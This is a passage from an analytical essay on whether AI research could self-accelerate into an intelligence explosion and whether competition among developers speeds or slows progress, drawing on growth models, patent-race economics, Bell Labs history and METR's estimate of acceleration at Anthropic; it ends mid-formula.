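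Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that produce it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) drew a similar lesson from more than thirty years of computer chess, in which ratings rose in a nearly straight line while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially.

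Whether this counts as slow depends on the scale. In chess, a lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64 percent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. A program that gains 1,000 points would be favoured by more than 300 to 1 against its old version. The same record is therefore linear in rating points but exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much AI research a system can do, which is what matters for the feedback.

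Thorstad's remaining objections are that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. Both are true, but the limits could be far above human ability. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, and notes that such growth is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. He also accepts that diminishing returns may have little effect on research that goes only somewhat beyond current knowledge. He could therefore be right to reject the singularity hypothesis even if AI far surpassed people by the 2040s.

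Thorstad's remaining argument is a good one against confidence in a long, accelerating explosion, but it is less persuasive as a reason to think one very unlikely. If AI research becomes fully automated and r is above 1, acceleration follows from a fairly ordinary growth equation. Full automation is the extraordinary assumption, and Thorstad mostly doesn't address it.

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the loop's strength works like k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, where the threshold is 1, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Each improvement would lead to further improvements a tenth to a fifth as large, and those would lead to still smaller ones. Together these later improvements would add only 11 to 25 percent to the original gain.

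Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's estimate for Anthropic contradicted this about six weeks later. One faster year at one company doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, so his main conclusion could still hold. The bigger uncertainty is whether k will stay the same. If AI takes over more of the research, each improvement in AI should affect more of the process, and a figure from 2026 could soon be out of date. Naam acknowledges that he may be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the article on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion and expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without one.

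### Growth spread over many groups

Robin Hanson, often counted among the gradualists, disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about where growth would happen. Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow much faster, while Yudkowsky expected "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of the term as a fast, local jump in one AI's capability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The two debated on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson gives a chance below 1 percent that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gives a chance above 10 percent.

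Robin Hanson's argument begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It keeps the best versions to itself and plans to keep improving them until it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this plan. Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and used its own tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

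Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too little of the work. If a tool accounts for 5 percent of a team's performance, making it 50 percent better raises performance by only 2.5 percent, and the team has little extra to reinvest. If the tool accounts for half, the gain is 25 percent. Engelbart's tools made it easier to edit a sentence but not to think of one. AI agents do part of the thinking, so Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about them than Hanson supposed. Frontier developers also resemble UberTool more than Engelbart's team did. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

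Hanson also argued from history that, although dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, only the arrival of humans, farming and industry brought a sudden and lasting increase in its overall rate. He concluded that one more factor, such as AI that can redesign itself, is unlikely to cause a fourth such increase. This is a reasonable starting point, though three cases are very few, and the gap between them shrank from perhaps two million years to about ten thousand. Yudkowsky objected that economic models of growth all assume unmodified human brains, an assumption that AI would break.

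Events have since tested several of their predictions. In 2011, Hanson wrote that superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast mental content and computing power, with new architectures a minor addition. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text using many chips, fit that well. But his example of a content-heavy system was Cyc, a database of knowledge entered by hand, whereas language models acquire their content through a general learning method. He also wrongly expected that digital copies of human brains would probably come before other AI.

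Yudkowsky was less accurate about the resources required. He expected the critical step to be the first working prototype, taught by a small group of programmers and perhaps running on a single 2 GHz processor. Frontier AI instead came from large companies with huge data centres, which makes a sudden takeover by an unnoticed project much less plausible. Hanson's argument still works against that scenario, but it doesn't show that the industry as a whole will improve gradually. Yudkowsky also said his argument would hold even if the intelligence explosion took two years, and Hanson's case is weaker against an explosion that slow inside one of the largest companies.

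In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas also dispute the idea of a single mind that improves itself, arguing that intelligence has always been social. They expect the next large increase in intelligence to come from many AI agents and people who specialise, argue and check one another's work, much as a city grows. They add that even a single reasoning model often works through a problem by simulating a debate among different perspectives.

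If they are right, running more copies of one model may achieve little. Salvaggio similarly warns that agents with the same training tend to converge on the same tasks, and that a self-improving system needs more varied input. In an online exchange about *rebooting the singularity*, one side argues that copying an excellent engineer should raise output almost in proportion, because every copy is equally able, while a company that hires more people has to settle for less able ones. The other side accepts this only for the first few copies.

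But a society of agents could grow quickly, and a single developer could train a varied population of agents and run all of it in its own data centres. Human groups may also be a poor guide to how well AI agents would work together. MIRI gives the example of Garry Kasparov, who won a game of chess against thousands of people coordinating online, and argues that they combined their abilities badly because human speech is slow. AI agents can exchange information far faster. So Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas give a plausible account of what an intelligence explosion would consist of, but little reason to expect it to be gradual.

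### Fast research with slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades even if methods improve quickly, because people, companies and laws change slowly. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it, which took about forty years. Products can also fail in ways that a developer's tests don't catch. A widely used sepsis-detection tool looked accurate to its developer but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

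This argument is strong for medicine and most of the economy, because a faster research loop would not remove the need for clinical trials or new factories. It is much weaker inside an AI company, where the developer is its own customer, mistakes in experimental code usually do little harm, and feedback arrives in hours. Programmers have also adopted AI faster than some experts expected. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems.

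Slow adoption could still hold back research by reducing the money available for it. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors that revenue is growing. If hospitals, banks and factories take decades to find good uses for AI, developers may not be able to pay for the chips their artificial researchers run on.

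## The case that many competing groups speed up progress

If hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, developers will need investors who keep paying anyway. Rivalry is one reason they might, because a company that expects to lose customers to a better model next year can't easily stop spending on its own next model. This is part of a broader argument that many competing groups speed up progress, which economists have long debated for inventions of all kinds. The argument combines four mechanisms, each with its own assumptions:

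- Rivalry draws in more money and talent. This assumes that the money buys more chips and researchers, and doesn't merely raise their price.
- Independent groups try different approaches, and the first success counts. This assumes that the groups really do differ, and that one large organisation would not have tried as many approaches.
- Fear of losing shortens the delays before a group trains or releases a model. This assumes that being first is very valuable, and that groups would otherwise have waited for a substantial time.
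- Advances spill over, so one group's discovery makes the others more productive. This assumes that discoveries spread quickly, and that groups still have a reason to make them when they do.

Extra money helps only if having more groups increases total resources. The other three mechanisms could work even if the groups had to split the resources a single group would have had.

### More rivals and more research

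Economists often model rivalry in research as a patent race, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it takes the whole reward. Such races are common in practice, particularly in information technology, according to *Does Winning A Patent Race Lead To More Follow-On Innovation?* (2017). In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays a lump sum at the start, which buys it a certain rate of success, roughly its chance of making the discovery in any one year. The firms succeed or fail independently, so their rates add up. If n firms each have a rate of h, the expected wait for the first discovery is

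1 / (n × h)

When another firm enters, each firm is less likely to win, so it invests less and h falls. But under a mild stability condition, the extra firm more than offsets this, and the discovery comes sooner.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assume instead that firms pay as they go and stop paying as soon as anyone succeeds. Each firm then invests more when rivals enter. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explains why the timing of payments changes the result. A new rival lowers a firm's expected reward whether firms pay up front or as they go, but it lowers the firm's expected cost only if they pay as they go, because it shortens the race.

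Suppose that a firm's rate of success rises with the square root of its spending, that firms discount future money at 5 percent a year, and that two firms can expect the first discovery in five years. If two more firms join the race, the models give these results:

| | Spending per firm | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 100 | 5.0 years |
| Four firms, no change in spending per firm | 100 | 2.5 years |
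| Four firms, costs paid up front (Loury) | 71 | 3.0 years |
| Four firms, running costs (Lee and Wilde) | 135 | 2.1 years |

AI companies have both kinds of cost, since a data centre commits them for years but they can end a research project at any time. With either kind, most of the gain comes from having twice as many firms at work.

But neither model limits the supply of money, chips or talent. In this example, total spending rises to 1.42 times its former level in Loury's model and 2.7 times in Lee and Wilde's, yet prices stay the same. When advanced chips are scarce, a new AI company gets many of its chips by outbidding other companies, so the real gain would be smaller.

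A company without rivals may also have less to gain from a better product. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, as Gilbert recounts in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006). Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its AI model, and a new model that makes the old one obsolete would earn $14 billion. The monopolist would gain only $4 billion a year from the new model, while a newcomer would gain the full $14 billion. However, if a newcomer is certain to build the new model unless the monopolist does so first, the monopolist will earn $14 billion if it builds the model and nothing if it doesn't. It then has as much reason to invest as the newcomer. A single serious challenger might therefore be enough to create most of this incentive.

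Arrow's argument and the patent-race models assume that the winner can keep the reward. Gilbert concludes that competition generally increases the incentive to innovate if inventors have exclusive rights, and generally reduces it if they don't. In Reinganum's model, every firm works more slowly if imitators earn more. In her example, imitators earn as much as the inventor, and four firms would each get 16 percent of what a monopolist would earn. Each additional rival in that example makes every firm try less hard.

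Unlike a patent holder, a company that leads in AI usually can't stop others from building an equally good model. At the rate estimated in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a frontier model that stayed the same while its rivals improved would lose about 94 percent of its market share in a year. This makes each advance less valuable, but it also prevents a company from relying on an old advance for income. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead. Rivalry could still increase spending in such a race, but models of races with a single permanent prize can't show by how much.

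In Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's, a firm's past research also has no effect on its current chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains. If past research does help, firms that fall behind may give up, and a race among many firms may end with one serious contender. AI that does AI research would make this more likely, because the company with the best model would also have the best artificial researchers. But Gilbert notes that firms are less likely to give up when discovery is uncertain, and in some simulations the firm that is behind spends more to catch up.

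### Several attempts at once

In the patent-race models, more firms usually bring more money. To see whether many groups would beat one group with the same total, suppose that four independent groups divide a fixed budget equally. If a group's chance of success per year is proportional to its budget raised to the power a, each group has (1/4)^a times the chance that a single group with the whole budget would have. As long as the chances are small, the four together have

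4 × (1/4)^a = 4^(1 − a)

times the single group's chance. The result depends on a:

- If a is 0.5, a group needs four times the budget to double its chance, so one big group uses its money inefficiently. Splitting the budget doubles the total chance. If the single group could expect to wait ten years, the four can expect to wait five.
- If a is 1, splitting makes no difference.
- If a is 1.2, a large group gets more out of each dollar than a small one. Splitting cuts the total chance to about 0.76 of what it was, and the expected wait rises from ten years to about thirteen.

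The exponent a is similar to the duplication parameter λ, but it describes a single group's returns to its whole budget. It probably changes with the size of that budget. Loury allowed for this by letting returns increase at first and diminish later, which seems realistic for AI. A group that can't afford a full-sized training run may have almost no chance of building a frontier model, so dividing a small budget among four groups would be a mistake. Splitting is more likely to help once every group can afford large runs.

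The calculation also assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. Suppose there are four possible approaches, each with an independent 30 percent chance of working. A group that backs one of them has at most a 30 percent chance of success. If four groups each back a different approach, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one approach works. If all four back the same approach, that chance stays at 30 percent, however hard they compete.

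But a single organisation could also fund four teams, so this argument works only if there is some reason it wouldn't. Its managers may choose all the projects and favour similar ideas, whereas people who disagree with them can leave and start a company. This probably matters most for full-sized training runs, since even a large developer can afford only a few at a time. Separate groups are more useful if they try different ideas in those runs than if they copy whatever worked for the leader.

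### Less time spent waiting

Competition might also change how groups use their resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build general AI and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, but a catastrophe would harm every firm, whichever caused it. In the model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms therefore raises both total speed and the risk of disaster if the technology arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward.

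The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect general AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do this "because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

Many groups could progress faster than one with the same total resources if competition led them to cut safety work. How much faster depends on how much they would otherwise have devoted to safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company uses 50 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable and 5 percent for safety research. If a company has to quadruple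 its research computing to double its pace, as Gan assumes, moving the entire safety share into capability research would shorten an 18-month period by only about two weeks. Competition would save much more time if it made companies skip months of testing or give up a planned pause.

Gan's main comparison gives a far larger effect. Three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, while the same companies under a common rule take 69. However, Gan assumed the 18 months, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that companies would choose that speed. The 69 months depends on another assumption from the same scenario, that development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. By Gan's formula, the slower pace means cutting capability research from 50 percent of computing power to about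 0.06 percent, nearly stopping it. The model therefore shows how competition could prevent a long delay that companies wanted for safety, but not that a single company would take 69 months if it thought the danger was small.

In Gan's model, each company races harder as more join, provided the total danger from the industry doesn't grow with the number of companies. If every new company adds its own danger, each may do less research as more join. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan expects no slowdown from it, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

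Fear of losing would have much less effect if being first were less valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not offer a first-mover advantage, since later companies can build on the leader's research and learn more about the market before they enter. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead companies to release AI too early when the first to do so has an advantage, but can also lead them to wait so that they can learn from a rival's experiments at no cost.

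Secrecy probably makes waiting harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so others see their new capabilities only after a delay. A company then can't tell whether a quiet rival has slowed down or is about to overtake it. Gan cites a similar result by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

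### Advances that spread between groups

Groups can also speed one another up without meaning to. They read one another's papers, reuse software, hire from the same pool of people and sometimes use the same AI models. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) shows that improvements spreading between groups could make AI research self-amplifying across the whole network even if it is not self-amplifying in any single group.

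Burtsev's measure compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. It works much like k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, with the same threshold of 1.

For example, suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements at that company and 0.4 at the other. Without sharing, one initial improvement leads to 0.7 of another, then 0.49, then 0.34, and the process dies out. With sharing, it leads to 1.1 further improvements across the two companies, then 1.21, then 1.33, and the process keeps growing. If real companies are in this position, having several of them could determine whether, and how soon, AI research by AI leads to an intelligence explosion.

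Burtsev compares three networks, each made up of three groups. In the closed network, companies share little, and the leading one is just at the threshold of self-amplification. In the open network, no company reaches the threshold alone, but strong sharing takes the network above it. In the global competition scenario, rival blocs put in more effort, share less evenly and take longer to absorb one another's advances. The table includes Burtsev's single-group reference case, with all times starting in 2026:

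| Scenario | Research effort | Delay before an improvement helps research | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single group | 1.0 | 0.5 years | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Closed network | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open network | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 4.4 |

Global competition produces human-level AI first, after about 9.0 years, but then takes about 4.4 more years to reach superintelligence. The open network takes only 2.8 years for that step, so it reaches superintelligence first, after a total of 12.6 years rather than 13.4. Extra effort gives the rival blocs an early lead, but sharing matters more later, when improvements have had time to build on one another.

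Burtsev emphasises that these scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. He chose the amounts of effort, delay and sharing to show different mechanisms, and nobody has yet measured how strongly one company's advances raise another's productivity. The dates also depend on his assumption, loosely based on expert surveys, that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 if AI didn't help with the research. The scenarios also don't show what happens if a fixed budget is divided among more groups. Each group puts in as much research effort as the single group, or nearly as much, so part of the gain may come from having more resources in total.

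Burtsev's results also depend on how hard companies would work if they had to share their discoveries. He sets effort in the open network 20 percent below the reference level. If the times in his model scale roughly with effort, effort could fall to about 40 percent below that level before the open network lost its lead over the closed one in reaching superintelligence. Gan's model implies a much larger drop. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. At a given level of capability and computing power, that would cut the pace of research by more than 95 percent, though only because Gan assumes such a high risk of catastrophe. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, so they can still gain a lead by working faster.

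## The case that competition adds little or slows progress

Critics of the view that rivalry speeds up AI argue that when companies keep findings private to protect a lead, nobody else can build on them. Rivals also repeat one another's experiments, divide scarce chips into smaller training runs, and compete away the profits that could pay for long-term research. If these losses are large enough, one well-funded organisation would reach human-level AI at least as soon as several competitors would.

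### Repeated work and private results

Suppose four companies each run 100 experiments, and 60 of these are obvious ones that all four run. Together they run 400 experiments but get only 220 distinct results, while a single organisation could have run 400 different ones. Large organisations duplicate work too, but a research director can look up what another team in the organisation has tried, including the failures, which rival companies mostly can't do.

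In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) point out that companies sometimes use this argument to defend a merger. They consider such defences fragile because there are as many reasons to expect a merger to reduce innovation as to increase it.

Publication would cut the waste, but AI companies seem to be publishing less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined preprints from 2021 to early 2025 and found less collaboration between universities and companies than expected. Neither measure captures the knowledge that spreads when staff change jobs.

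Secrecy matters more when companies' methods differ widely. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated each developer's efficiency from the size of its models. They estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Giving everyone the best methods could therefore help a lot, but the biggest advantages are in small models, so the gain at the frontier is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

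*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) cites work by Ashish Arora and colleagues, who argue that companies weigh what research is worth to them against how much it helps their rivals, and that this has contributed to a decline in corporate research. Competition can therefore discourage companies from paying for research when findings leak, and lead rivals to pay for the same research again when findings stay secret.

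### One large run or four smaller ones

The earlier formula for splitting a budget treated success as all or nothing. But the quality of a model varies with the size of its training run, and so far size has mattered a great deal. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to training compute. In their data, which end in March 2025, the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in methods were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

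If four projects each have a quarter of the chips and use the same method as a single project with all of them, each has about 0.62 times the single project's odds of success. Where the single project's model would score 50 percent, each of the four smaller models would score 38 percent, and having four of them doesn't make any of them better.

But if the methods differ, the four groups get four chances to find a good one, and only the best result counts. Mertens and colleagues found very large differences even between models from the same company. After they allowed for size and release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Suppose each run's efficiency is an independent draw from a bell curve, on a logarithmic scale, with that spread. The best of four draws is then typically 4.4 times as efficient as an average one, which slightly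 more than makes up for having a quarter of the chips. Other spreads give different answers:

| Efficiency at the 90th percentile relative to the 10th | Effective compute of the best of four small runs, relative to one large run |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 |
| 10 times | 0.6 |
| 41 times (MMLU-Pro) | 1.1 |
| 186 times (a test of difficult mathematics) | 2.0 |

The two sides break even when the spread is about 32-fold. But the draws are probably not fully independent, because researchers at different companies read the same papers and have similar training. If half the variance comes from methods that all four groups share, the figure of 1.1 falls to 0.7. The measured spread also includes small and specialised models, and serious attempts at a frontier model probably differ less.

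So one large run works better than four searches when people know roughly what to build, and worse when they don't. A single project can also get some of the benefit of a wide search, without shrinking its final run, by first trying many ideas on small models. That doesn't help with ideas that work only at full size.

### Lower profits and safer bets

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition can discourage invention by removing the profits that reward it. Personal computer processors may be an example. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimated that processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster if Intel had faced no competition from AMD.

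The effect is small, and it may not carry over to AI. In Goettler's summary of the study, competition increases innovation if the market grows fast or buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. Processors also last for years, so even a monopolist has to improve them to sell to people who already own one. An AI monopolist that charges by the month could keep earning money from an old model.

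Competition may also change what kind of research companies do. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, a forum post about what to expect when an AI company splits in two, suggests that rivalry speeds up straightforward engineering, such as training larger models, but slows the discovery of new approaches. A company that has to release a better model in six months will find it hard to justify a project that might produce results in five years. Several studies cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) found that AI research narrowed as industry's role in it grew. Rivalry might be the cause, but companies without rivals could also favour research that suits their products. A narrow focus would bring human-level AI sooner if larger versions of known methods are enough, but could delay it if a new idea is necessary.

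### The proposal for a single Western project

Some people have proposed merging Western companies' projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the US government merged these projects or closed all but the leading one.

Merging the companies into one project would stop them from racing one another, but it might change less than it seems. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, because some customers want safer products and rivals look for faults.

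The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling the chips should speed up American research and increase the American lead. With a larger lead, the United States could slow down later and still stay ahead, so a faster start might mean less racing overall. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to slow down. Forethought has no firm view on the net effect. It tentatively opposes a merger, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power, which has little to do with speed.

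In Gan's scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. By Gan's formula, one project with all three companies' chips would take about 12.5 months if it also used 50 percent of them for research. It would be slower than the three rivals only if it used less than about 17 percent for research. These rough estimates assume that the rivals share no discoveries and that a large organisation uses chips as well as a small one.

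Forethought lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the things that could cancel this gain. One reader replied that the analysis had missed the most important consideration, that centralisation would probably slow progress massively. The reader gave the example of nuclear fusion, where many groups worked and learned quickly in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after most of the funding went to one design, the tokamak. The reader did not consider the Manhattan Project a counterexample, because almost nobody in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it.

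Another reader objected that fusion needed magnets and materials that did not exist in the 1960s. If so, fusion may have become centralised because it was hard, not the other way round. The example is too uncertain to show that a merger would slow AI massively, but it shows how a merger could go wrong. If the managers of the only project choose a poor method, no rival can show that another works better.

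### Bell Labs

Defenders of concentrated research often point to Bell Labs, the research arm of the Bell System, which had more than 85 percent of the American telephone market. Its researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and won nine Nobel Prizes. Important inventions therefore don't require rivalry. It's harder to say whether more competition would have led to more of them, but economists have studied several occasions when Bell's hold on its technology or market weakened.

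Bell's parent company, AT&T, began licensing its transistor patents in 1952 and held symposia to teach outsiders how to use them. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2022) found that the transistor then spread much faster into other technologies. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced Bell to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimates that other companies' inventions building on these patents rose by 17 percent over the next five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Almost none of it was in telecommunications, where Bell could still refuse to connect other companies' telephones to its network.

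That changed in 1984, when the government separated Bell's local telephone companies from the rest of the business. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that telecommunications patents by American inventors then rose 19 percent relative to similar fields, and that inventors tried a wider range of approaches. Bell's own patents fell by 24 percent, but its number of top inventions did not. Bell had also held inventions back. According to *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023), it developed an answering machine in 1934 but kept it from the public because managers feared that people would use their telephones less.

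These results count against the claim that research moves fastest in one protected laboratory. But they come from patents, which are a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, and neither the settlement nor the breakup split Bell Labs and its budget among rival laboratories. Research spending in telecommunications rose after 1984, so the newcomers brought their own money. The studies therefore support letting outsiders use a leading laboratory's discoveries and enter its market, but they can't show whether four smaller laboratories would have invented the transistor sooner.

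### Innovation under moderate competition

Competition might increase innovation up to a point and then reduce it. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found this pattern in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low companies' profits were relative to sales. Innovation rose with competition, peaked when profits after the cost of capital were around 5 percent of sales, and then fell. Changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisation, gave a similar curve.

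They explain this with an example of two companies. If one has better technology, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If they are level, each earns 5 when they avoid a price war and nothing when they compete fiercely. Fierce competition therefore raises the reward for pulling ahead of an equal from 5 to 10, so level companies do more research. But it lowers the immediate reward for catching up from 5 to nothing, so a company that has fallen behind does less. Most industries are level when competition is weak, so more competition increases research. Once competition is intense, more of it reduces research, because most industries then have a leader and a discouraged follower.

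Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U between competition and innovation "has held up reasonably well", though Griffith helped discover it. They also cite studies that found only a positive or only a negative relationship, and conclude that the relationship is positive more often than not.

AI developers are hard to place on this curve. It measures competition by profit margins, so its peak does not correspond to any particular number of companies. A developer that spends more on research than it earns would count as facing extreme competition, even if it charges customers far more than it costs to serve them. Leaders in the model also stop innovating, because followers automatically copy their previous technology, whereas leading AI developers keep training new models. The more useful finding for AI is that innovation is higher, and peaks at a higher level of competition, in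 industries where companies are technologically close. Rivalry probably makes the leading developers work harder if they stay close, but if automated research lets one pull far ahead, the others may give up.

Hard disk drives are a closer comparison, since the number of makers fell from about a dozen to three in twenty years. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) found that innovation rises with the number of companies and then levels off. In simulations they presented in 2019, allowing mergers all the way to a monopoly produced about 7 percent fewer innovations than blocking them once three companies were left. Blocking them at six produced only 3 percent more innovations than blocking them at three. Going from one serious AI developer to three might therefore matter more than going from three to six, although disk makers did not need frontier-sized training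 runs.

### New groups and new resources

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether new groups divide a fixed supply of chips and researchers or add to it. If the supply is fixed, more groups means smaller groups, and the drawbacks of duplicated work and small training runs apply in full. The case against competition is much weaker if each new group brings its own chips and staff, because the existing groups lose nothing.

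Gan makes the second comparison, giving every new company its own computing power. Two racing companies take about 28 months to get through the period, three take 18, and four take under 15. The companies share no discoveries, so the gain comes entirely from moving chips from serving customers to research. With four companies, they use 95 percent of their chips for research and none for customers, which no real company could sustain for long.

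Most real cases fall between the two. Suppose three companies would have 100,000 chips each if they had no other competitors. A newcomer then acquires 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 would otherwise have gone to those three. Each of them loses a fifth of its chips. If the pace of progress depends on the square root of research computing, as Gan assumes, each slows by about 11 percent. The newcomer speeds up the field only if it overtakes them, makes discoveries that they can use, or scares them into spending more on research. If all its chips come from new factories that its own investors paid for, it doesn't slow anyone down.

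## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Rivalry affects how many people and chips are devoted to AI, but it doesn't determine how much those people get done with AI's help. Until late 2026, almost all the evidence on how much AI helps them came from AI companies. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The think tank IFP examined their case and found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but also that how much this would speed up AI was less well understood.

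The labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective work. It is larger than the speed-up in AI progress, because progress also depends on chips and time for experiments. A company whose researchers work ten times as fast may improve its models only twice as fast, so figures of 2 and 10 for the same company can both be right.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit eleven weeks of access between August and October. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was not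 paid, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's records of them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Most of the numbers METR could publish come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the main analysis, scores after October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

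The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A further uncertainty comes from the way such an index converts test results into ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

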